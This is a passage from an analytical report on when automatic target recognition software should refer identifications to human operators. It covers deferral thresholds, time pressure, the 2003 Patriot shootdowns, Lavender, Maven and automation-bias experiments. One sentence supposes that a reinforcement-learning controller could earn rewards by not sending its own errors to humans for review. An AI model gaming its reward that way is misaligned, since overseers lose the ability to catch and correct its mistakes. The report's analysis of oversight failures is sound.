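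Leitão and colleagues also object that learning to defer requires a human answer for every training case. Fraud analysts might review only the 5% of purchases the software finds hardest, and their answers on those are a poor guide to how they would do on the rest. A military that already uses a plain threshold would likewise have plenty of data on how its operators handle low-scoring images and none on how they handle high-scoring ones. It would have to pay people to label easy images as well, and again whenever the enemy changed its methods.

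Sometimes no one learns what the correct classification was. A shop that declines a purchase does not find out whether it was fraudulent. Likewise, a unit that holds fire may never learn what the vehicle was, and after a strike there may be little left to inspect.

Later work, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews, extends the method to several experts. Leitão and colleagues point out that one such extension needs every team member's answer on every case. They add that current methods ignore workload, so an analyst who is better than the others at everything gets all the cases.

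Estimates of the operator's accuracy can also be badly off. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested Mozannar and Sontag's method on a standard set of small photographs, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. For 39.4% of the test images, the estimated probability that the expert was right was above 1, which is impossible. This happens because the method calculates the estimate as d/(1 − d), where d is the "defer" output, so the estimate exceeds 1 whenever d is above one half.

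The system may still refer the right cases, because it only has to determine whether the operator or the software is better. But a probability estimate of 1.3 cannot be used to weigh harm against benefit. Even after Verma and Nalisnick capped the estimates at 1, the estimates differed from the true frequency by 7.6 percentage points on average. Training the network differently reduced this error to 3.0 points with no loss of accuracy.

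These methods have had little testing on real operators. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-rays. The methods also have a limit in principle. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the more finely an operator's skill varies from case to case, the more finely the referring program must model it. At the extreme, the program would contain so much of the operator's knowledge that the operator might no longer be needed.

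### When a higher threshold makes things worse

A plain threshold needs no model of the operator, but it needs scores that put the cases in roughly the right order. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition. Let A(t) be the accuracy on all cases that score at least t. Raising t never lowers A(t) if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of scores where accuracy is higher than on all the cases above them taken together.

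The proof uses the fact that the accuracy above a low threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy above a higher threshold and the accuracy of the band between the two. Raising the threshold removes the band, which increases accuracy if the band was less accurate than the rest and reduces it if the band was more accurate. Doku acknowledges that the condition amounts to requiring that confidence means what it should. Engineers can check the condition on labelled data before they use a threshold. The worked example meets it, since accuracy rises from 50% to 70% to 98%.

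Decoys could make a system fail the check. Suppose an enemy sets out decoys that look like perfect tanks and hides its real tanks under nets. Of 100 identifications scored above 0.95, 60 are right. Of 100 scored between 0.85 and 0.95, 90 are right. With a threshold of 0.85, 75% of the unreviewed labels are correct. If a cautious commander raises the threshold to 0.95, this falls to 60%, because the operator now reviews mostly real tanks while the decoys still go unreviewed.

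According to Doku, gating by confidence works in some places and fails in others because the source of the uncertainty differs. Structural uncertainty comes from too little data, for example about a new customer or a rare diagnosis. Contextual uncertainty comes from something the system does not observe, such as a change in people's tastes since it collected its data. A gate should work well for structural uncertainty, because the system can count how much data it has, but badly for contextual uncertainty, because plentiful old data produce high confidence even after the world has changed.

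Tests on film ratings fit this account. The system predicted how users would rate films, with the number of earlier ratings as its measure of confidence. For new users, dropping more of the least certain predictions steadily lowered the typical error, from 1.057 rating points with none dropped to 1.012 with a quarter dropped. When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, dropping 10% lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035.

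Re-estimating the cut-off on recent data did not help, because the cases were in the wrong order and moving the cut-off does not reorder them. A different measure of confidence helped more. When Doku trained five models and treated their disagreement as uncertainty, the error fell almost without interruption, from 1.024 to 1.001.

Doku found no inversions in hospital records, and the gate worked on them but saved little labour. The software assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways and got 35% of them right. Above a score of 0.8 it was right 93% of the time, but only 3% of the stays scored that high.

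The evidence for failure comes mainly from a single set of film ratings, where the differences in error are small, and Doku tested nothing related to targeting. Still, the distinction between structural and contextual problems applies fairly naturally to targeting. Having few training images of a vehicle type is a structural problem, and a threshold should catch much of it. An enemy repainting its trucks after the last update is a contextual problem, and such problems are common in war.

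### A controller with a risk dial

Chow's rule and the cost-weighted rule require someone to state costs as numbers. Lowrance and colleagues doubt that commanders would find it intuitive to translate the risk they accept into a confidence threshold, so they gave their controller a dial for risk tolerance. The controller combines the dial setting with the software's confidence using fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to one category and partly to another.

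Suppose the risk-tolerance dial is set to 33 out of 100 and the confidence is 66. The controller sorts both into categories: the risk tolerance counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and the confidence as half "moderate" and half "high". Four of the nine rules apply, one for each pairing, and each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule outputs 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. If the four outputs are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, their weighted average is 0.5. The controller chooses minimum involvement below 0.25, maximum above 0.75 and moderate in between, so this target gets moderate involvement.

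The dial plays roughly the same role as the ratio H/B. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept less risk in a dense city, where civilians make H large, and more when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops, which makes B large. The cost-weighted rule turns an H/B ratio of 99 into a threshold of 0.99, but the dial has no units, and nothing in the controller's design connects a setting of 33 to any number of wrong labels.

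Blending the categories does not remove cut-offs either, because the limits of 0.25 and 0.75 still apply at the end. If the dial is set to exactly "moderate", and the rule for high confidence and moderate tolerance calls for minimum involvement, the average drops below 0.25 once confidence passes 66. If the scores are calibrated, about a third of the labels just above that point are wrong, and all of them reach the authorising officer unchecked. If the officer did not catch these errors, the cost-weighted rule would allow such labels through only if a wrong attack were at most about twice as bad as a right one is good.

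The categories in the paper are illustrative, not recommended settings, so this does not predict how a finished system would behave. Still, it means that whoever programs the categories influences the threshold as much as the commander who sets the dial, and the commander may not know this.

Lowrance and colleagues would let designers add inputs, such as the software's choice of weapon and the likelihood of harm to civilians or friendly forces. Adding the likelihood of harm would bring the controller closer to a real estimate of H, but it would also make the controller harder to inspect. With three categories per input, a controller with three inputs needs 27 rules, and one with four needs 81.

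Without a trial of the controller, nobody knows whether it would save time or how many errors it would let through. As one next step, Lowrance and colleagues suggest replacing the written rules with reinforcement learning, in which the software would learn from rewards and penalties based on whether a human later had to correct its decisions. This has the same weakness as the fraud data, because a wrong label that nobody checks is never corrected. The software could therefore earn rewards by not sending its errors to people for review.

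## How time pressure moves the threshold

A military may be unable to keep to the deferral threshold it chose by weighing harm against benefit. Each referral takes an operator's time, while the software identifies objects as fast as the sensors supply images. When referrals arrive faster than operators can review them, the unit has to refer fewer cases, spend less time on each, or leave some unreviewed.

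### The cap on referrals

Operators' capacity limits the share of identifications that a unit can refer:

highest share referred = reviews possible per hour / identifications per hour

The earlier example, in which the software declared 1,000 targets and got 54 wrong, did not account for time. Suppose the software makes 100 identifications an hour and one operator needs four minutes to review a case. The operator can review 15 cases an hour, so the unit can refer at most 15% of identifications. At a threshold of 0.9, the unit refers 10%, or 10 cases an hour, which leaves the operator 20 minutes to spare.

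Then more drones arrive, and the pace rises to 500 identifications an hour. At the same threshold, the operator would now receive 50 cases an hour but can still review only 15, which is 3% of all identifications.

The unit could lower the threshold so that only 3% of cases go to the operator. Out of every 1,000 identifications, the operator then sees the 30 with the lowest scores. Fifteen of these are errors, and the operator, who catches three in four, stops about 11. The operator never sees the other 39 errors, so about 43 remain, up from 27 at the slower pace.

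Alternatively, the unit could keep the threshold at 0.9 and cut each review to 72 seconds. If the operator then catches only half of the 36 errors among the referred cases, 18 get through. Another 18 are in cases the operator never sees, so 36 errors go uncaught in total.

The catch rate of one half is an assumption, and only experiments on operators could replace it with a measured figure. In this example, rushed reviews leave fewer errors than the lower threshold as long as the operator catches more than 31% of the errors in the referred cases. But outsiders would find rushed reviews harder to detect, because a changed threshold appears in the system's settings, while a unit that rushes its reviews can still truthfully report a threshold of 0.9 and a referral rate of 10%.

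With more operators, the unit would not have to choose. Fifty reviews at four minutes each take 200 minutes, so four operators could handle an hour's referrals. Checking all 500 identifications in the same hour would take 34 operators, which is why triage appeals to a unit under pressure.

Counting errors per 1,000 identifications understates the effect of the faster pace. At 100 identifications an hour, 27 remaining errors per 1,000 amount to fewer than three an hour, while at 500 an hour, 43 per 1,000 amount to about 21 an hour. Even with four operators and no loss of quality, the faster pace would produce 13 or 14 errors an hour.

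The lower threshold also implies a different view of harm. In the 70 cases that the operator no longer reviews, the identification is right 70% of the time. Under engagement triage, the system would attack all 70, which the cost-weighted rule allows only if a wrong attack is at most 2.3 times as bad as a right one is good. The threshold fell because identifications came faster, not because anyone decided that wrong attacks had become less harmful. As a defender of the scheme could argue, a fast battle is sometimes a desperate one in which each right attack is worth more, but a backlog doesn't measure how much more.

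The cap also overstates what operators can do, because referrals don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random times and every review takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = review time × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of the operator's time spent on reviews. With 10 referrals an hour, u is two thirds and the average wait is four minutes. With 14 referrals an hour, one below the cap, the average wait rises to 28 minutes. In that time, a truck that a drone saw on the road could reach the next town. A unit that needs answers within minutes therefore has to leave its operators idle for part of every hour, which a commander short of people may see as waste.

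### When nobody answers in time

If the unit keeps the threshold at 0.9 and still takes four minutes per review, then at 500 identifications an hour, 35 of the 50 referrals get no answer within the hour. The timeout rule determines what happens to them.

If the rule for unanswered cases is to hold fire, the cases stay open and the queue grows. After one hour, a new referral would wait 140 minutes. If the rule is to drop the case, the queue clears, but the system loses track of the object unless a sensor detects it again. If the rule is to attack, the system treats the case as if the operator had approved it.

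The table compares these rules with the other responses for engagement triage at 500 identifications an hour, on the assumption that the operator takes the lowest scores first. As before, it excludes true targets that the operator wrongly rejects.

| Response | Cases reviewed per 1,000 | Wrong attacks | True targets not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to refer 3% | 30 | 43 | 0 |
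| Keep 0.9, review each case in 72 seconds | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| Keep 0.9, attack when nobody answers | 30 | 43 | 0 |
| Keep 0.9, hold fire or drop the case when nobody answers | 30 | 22 | 49 |
| Keep 0.9, use four operators | 100 | 27 | 0 |

The system attacks the same 70 targets without review whether a military lowers the threshold or has the system attack when a referral goes unanswered. The military could therefore announce a strict threshold and cancel its effect with the timeout rule.

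Switching the timeout rule from "attack" to "hold fire" prevents 21 wrong attacks per 1,000 identifications, while lowering the threshold so that the system refers 3% adds about 16. The timeout rule matters more as the pace rises. If identifications come so fast that the operator reaches almost none of the referrals, nearly all 54 errors remain under the "attack" rule. Under the "hold fire" rule, only the 18 that scored above 0.9 remain, however slow the operator is, but the system misses many more targets.

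Identification triage also needs a timeout rule for referrals that nobody answers. The system can hold the referral or send it to the authorising officer with the software's label attached. If it sends the referral, the officer needs to know that the label's confidence fell below the threshold and that no one has reviewed it since, because otherwise the label looks the same as one that passed.

How much a missed target costs depends on the type of engagement. The cost-weighted rule gave holding fire a value of zero, which suits a tank parked in a depot but not a missile on its way to a barracks. Let L be the harm that a real target does if nobody stops it. Holding fire then has an expected value of −pL, and attacking is better when

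p > H / (H + B + L)

With H = 99B and L = 0, the threshold is 0.99, as before. If a missile that gets through does as much harm as a wrong attack, L equals H and the threshold falls to about 0.50. Lowering the threshold under fire can therefore be reasonable, and so can a rule to attack by default.

Lowering the threshold to save time is harder to defend in a planned strike than when the enemy sets the deadline. A warehouse will usually still be there after another hour of checking, so waiting does little harm. The time pressure comes mostly from the commander's own schedule or a wish for more targets, and the commander can change both.

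### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, has a semi-automatic mode that holds fire unless an operator authorises the engagement and an automatic mode that fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles in a nuclear war, when its users would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many other aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. According to Hawley, this changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles that left too little time for an operator to take part in each step.

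During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the automatic approach did what the Army had adopted it to do. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot units also fired on two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and three aircrew died.

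Prevalence accounts for much of this. The Board counted some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one mistake in 20,500 flights, so the system would have seemed more than 99.99% reliable if mistakes were counted per flight. But Hawley counted only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were attacks on friendly aircraft. The Board similarly noted that with up to 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

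The Tornado, the first of the two, was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft should have answered an electronic "friend or foe" query but did not, most likely because of a power failure its crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

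The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes, including the criteria the computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The board of inquiry considered that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria work much like a low threshold for attack, since they let more objects qualify as hostile.

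The board also found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A few more seconds would have supplied better evidence without a software change. But training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may also die, and the large L in the formula represents that loss.

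US Central Command's investigators judged the crew less harshly. They found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). This makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on a human check, because a crew that was present, able to hold fire and following the rules still shot down the jet.

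The F-18 was shot down because the system was set to fire by default. After the first shootdown, commanders ordered units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but the units stayed in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or forgot that the units were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for a missile, found none and hit the F-18.

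The standby order had worked as a "hold fire" rule on top of an "attack" rule. It protected aircraft only until someone lifted it, and a single order that sounded like preparation was enough to lift it. A weapon designer could reduce this risk by requiring separate commands to ready a launcher and to permit it to fire.

The US Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, then barred them from engaging, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before permission does. No more missiles came, so the stricter rule never let one through. The rule was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

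The capacity formula fits these events only if the hour is replaced by the time available for a decision. Eleven engagements in 30 days, spread over dozens of units, are a tiny average workload. But the general who commanded the Army's air defence centre described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator cannot complete a four-minute review in that minute, however idle the rest of the day was.

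The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design. Hawley likewise warns that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who must approve each shot. Both points suggest that the default should depend on how many hostile and friendly objects are in the air, but Patriot mostly offered an all-or-nothing choice between its two modes.

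Patriot is weaker evidence about confidence thresholds themselves because it sorted radar tracks by flight path and other characteristics, not images by score, and the British inquiry describes criteria that a track either met or failed. Faulty equipment, including the Tornado's transponder, and poor communications also played a part, and a higher threshold would not have fixed either problem. The battery that shot down the aircraft was still waiting for its communications suite to arrive from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

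### Lavender and the demand for targets

The Israeli system Lavender reportedly rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for planned strikes, in which the attacker largely sets the pace. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. One senior officer, called B. in the article, said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He described constant pressure from his superiors to supply more targets.

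Lavender's cut-off works differently from a deferral threshold. The system left people below the cut-off unmarked, so lowering it added potential targets. In both schemes, though, lowering the number lets through lower-confidence cases.

According to B., the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the total changed as the cut-off moved. The definition of a Hamas operative also changed, and at times it was broad enough to include police and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The meaning of a rating of 90 therefore depended on whom the developers and commanders counted as operatives.

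The magazine reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. A sample of that size can measure accuracy reasonably well, but only for the cut-off in force when it was drawn, so the check has to be repeated whenever the cut-off moves. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people and labels 900 of them correctly. If a lower cut-off adds 500 people and only 300 of them are labelled correctly, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

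Under the cost-weighted rule, 90% accuracy with no further check is enough only if a wrong attack does at most nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The officers said that the army usually bombed the marked men at home, often with their families, and that many of the men were of low military importance. Both would raise the ratio of harm to good.

B. also described the 20-second checks and said he did dozens of them a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks take 20 minutes, so their number alone does not explain why they were so short. The officers may have had other duties, and each strike still required an assessment of harm to bystanders. But the sources also gave reasons unrelated to a full queue. B. said that officers reduced their checks after finding that the system was right most of the time. Another officer said that only a senior commander was worth an analyst's time and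 that the army accepted the risk of error for junior militants.

This amounts to triage by rank. People focus on the most valuable targets, whereas under the rules in the previous section they focus on the cases where they are most likely to prevent harm. A mistake about a supposed junior militant can kill as many bystanders as a mistake about a commander.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians.

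The accounts conflict partly because the IDF describes what its directives require, while B. describes what he and his colleagues did, and officers can ignore a sound directive. The IDF's denial that any predictive system exists is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The system he described had been used by the army in 2021, and he did not call it Lavender.

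The article attributes the days with a lower threshold only to B. Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes Lavender as a system that assigns ratings to people, and the NZ Herald reports that it uses a percentage score, but neither confirms that the cut-off moved with demand. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, the reporter said that he normally wants at least three witnesses for a major claim that rests on testimony alone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

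If B. is right, demand for targets can lower a cut-off even when no enemy missile is in the air and the software has not changed. That is evidence about how commanders behave and could apply to any system with an adjustable score. It is weak evidence about the accuracy of ATR, because Lavender rated people, not objects in sensor images. The Gospel, a separate Israeli system that lists buildings and other structures, is closer to ATR. According to the NZ Herald, soldiers used its image recognition to find small changes in years of satellite images, and a former military leader said this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst still vetted its recommendations before a senior officer added them to the list of targets.

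### Maven and the pace of strikes

The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to American forces, grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes the current system as combining satellite images and other sensor data with intelligence on enemy forces. It then gives commanders options for striking a target.

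There is good evidence that use of the Maven Smart System has grown. By 2025 it had spread across the US armed services and to NATO, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense wrote in a memo that it would become a program of record, the Pentagon's term for an established programme, by the end of the fiscal year. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon counted more than 100,000 users in September 2026. That is more than five times the figure for May 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same group.

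The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast forces with such a system can strike. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about 42 an hour, and 13,000 after a month, or about 18 an hour. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate that the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, or 13 to 21 an hour.

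These numbers alone do not show that anyone skipped a check. At 42 targets an hour, three analysts could give each one a four-minute review. Even half-hour reviews would need only 21 analysts at a time. Commanders also had the chance to prepare many of the first day's targets before the war, when they were not under time pressure.

The capacity formula uses the number of objects the software identifies, so the number of targets struck is also the wrong input. The only hourly figure in the reporting on Maven is a slogan, "a thousand decisions." NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* calls it a mantra and explains it as the practice of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. If a unit did work at that pace, it would need 67 analysts to check every object for four minutes each, or seven if the threshold referred 10% of the objects to them.

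Reports about staffing need similar care. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American newspaper reports, says that about 20 people can now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at "Machine Speed"*, which also summarises the Washington Post's reporting, ties the figure to one unit of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, so it does not measure staffing in the Iran campaign. If 20 people had to sort 1,000 objects an hour, each object would get 72 seconds of one person's time, the same as in the example's hurried reviews.

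Public sources do not show how Maven's users handle confidence scores in combat. US Central Command has not described the precise role of commercial AI in the campaign, according to International Business Times, and Palantir maintains that military commanders make the final decisions. Palantir's claim is consistent with both full checking and identification triage. If true, it would rule out engagement triage, but the company has an interest in making that claim.

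Accuracy is just as hard to judge from outside. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. A useful comparison would have Maven and human analysts label the same images, with the true answers known, at the pace of a real operation. It would also give separate error rates for high and low scores, because a scheme that skips checks on high scores depends on the error rate among them. Without such data, outsiders cannot replace the invented error rates in the capacity example with real ones.

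Palantir's executives have instead stressed speed and labour savings. Its chief technology officer said that AI let US forces achieve more than twice as much per day as in earlier operations, with far fewer analysts. This could leave people more time for difficult cases, depending on how commanders use the time saved, but the early experience is not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) analysed early experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when AI came into use there, although this does not prove that the software caused the rise.

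Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If each additional strike contributes less to winning the war, the benefit B in the cost-weighted rule shrinks as the campaign goes on. The threshold for an attack should then rise, but pressure for more targets pushes it down.

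No deferral threshold would necessarily have caught the campaign's deadliest known error. Money.bg reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found an American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 165 people died, most of them girls between 7 and 12. People familiar with the inquiry blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and satellite images showed bright murals on its walls.

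On this account, the error lay in an old record. If the strike was based on that record, a scheme that refers only low-scoring identifications would not have sent the case to a person for review. A person who compared the coordinates with a recent image might have noticed the murals. The reports do not establish whether anyone checked or, if nobody did, whether the pace of the first strikes was the reason.

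## What operators do with the cases they are sent

The worked example assumed that an operator catches three in four of the wrong labels among the referrals. If the real figure is close to zero, a referral takes time and names a person as responsible for the decision without improving it. Experiments with soldiers, cadets, doctors and members of the public give some idea of what to expect, although none described here tested trained operators on real referrals from a target recognition system.

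### What a review can add

In the example, 36 of the 100 referrals have a wrong label. Suppose one operator rejects 27 of these and 6 of the 64 correct ones. A second operator rejects every second case without looking, which removes 18 wrong labels and 32 correct ones. Both complete 100 reviews, and the second operator rejects more cases (50 against 33), but does no better than chance at identifying wrong labels.

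Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, expresses the difference as a number called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of wrong labels that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct labels rejected. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The first operator has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, which gives a d′ of about 2. The second has 50% for both, so d′ is zero.

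Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, can lower d′. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming that a tractor is a tank. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is reliable. By their account, the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

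### How people use a machine's label

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a study for the US Air Force of how software cues on radar images affect operators' performance. Twelve volunteers at an Air Force base looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 images, once without help and once with four boxes marking likely targets. Every image contained the launcher and two other vehicles. None of the volunteers had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar studies. The table shows how often they found the launcher.

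| Boxes on the image | Open ground | Edge of a wood | Scattered trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on the launcher and one other vehicle | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues concluded that cues that are all false alarms are worse than no cues. The false boxes led volunteers to miss the launcher more often where trees made it harder to find, but on open ground they still found it every time. Across all the images, the boxes left accuracy at 79% but raised the volunteers' confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

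However, the two figures cover different sets of images. The 79% without boxes is for all 180 images, while the 71% is for only the 60 on which the software missed every vehicle. Those 60 may have been harder for people too. Since average accuracy was the same with and without boxes, differences between the images could explain much of the drop.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. A figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots above the figure showed the software's estimate of how likely it was to be an enemy. This estimate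 became more accurate as the figure approached.

The display had little evident effect on the overall error rate, but it did change the kind of errors soldiers made about distant figures with a clear pattern. Without the display, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" and were wrong 18% of the time when they did. With it, they were less cautious, and 33% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, although the margins of error overlap. Gardony and colleagues interpret this loss of caution as a sign that soldiers relied more on the display when they could not see the target well. The display was also least accurate at long range.

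In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each image. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, that was presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Automation bias was greatest among people with a little experience of AI and lower among those with more.

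In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the image was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilian group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it.

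The cadets' military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the young members of the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

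Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject correct advice about 90% of the time. The number of trials counted is also close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the person's first answer. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

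### What operators learn from a referral itself

An operator who receives a referral knows before looking at the image that the software's score was below the threshold. In the worked example, this raises the chance that the label is wrong from 5.4% to 36%. An operator who doesn't know that a case is a referral, or what a referral means, may trust the label far too much.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied what to tell people when software defers a case to them. Participants looked at 80 photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether each one showed an animal. The software had deferred on all 80. Depending on the image, participants learned that it had deferred, what it had predicted, both or neither. Telling them about the deferral while hiding the prediction significantly improved their accuracy,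 possibly because people look harder when they expect a difficult case.

Bondi and colleagues chose the images so that the software was right on half of them, which made its predictions no better than chance. Hiding a more accurate prediction could deprive people of useful information.

A deferral message can also introduce a new error. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with AI support. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model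 defers to you" instead.

The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction. The last column gives d′ calculated from the average rates, where a needed treatment counts as a hit and an unneeded one as a false alarm.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% | 0.10 |
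| Same predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% | 0.43 |

Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions could barely tell who needed treatment. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than when they worked without AI. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not.

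Before starting, the clinicians in the deferral group had to acknowledge that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may still have assumed that it did, or the predictions that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so it isn't clear that experience with AI explains the difference.

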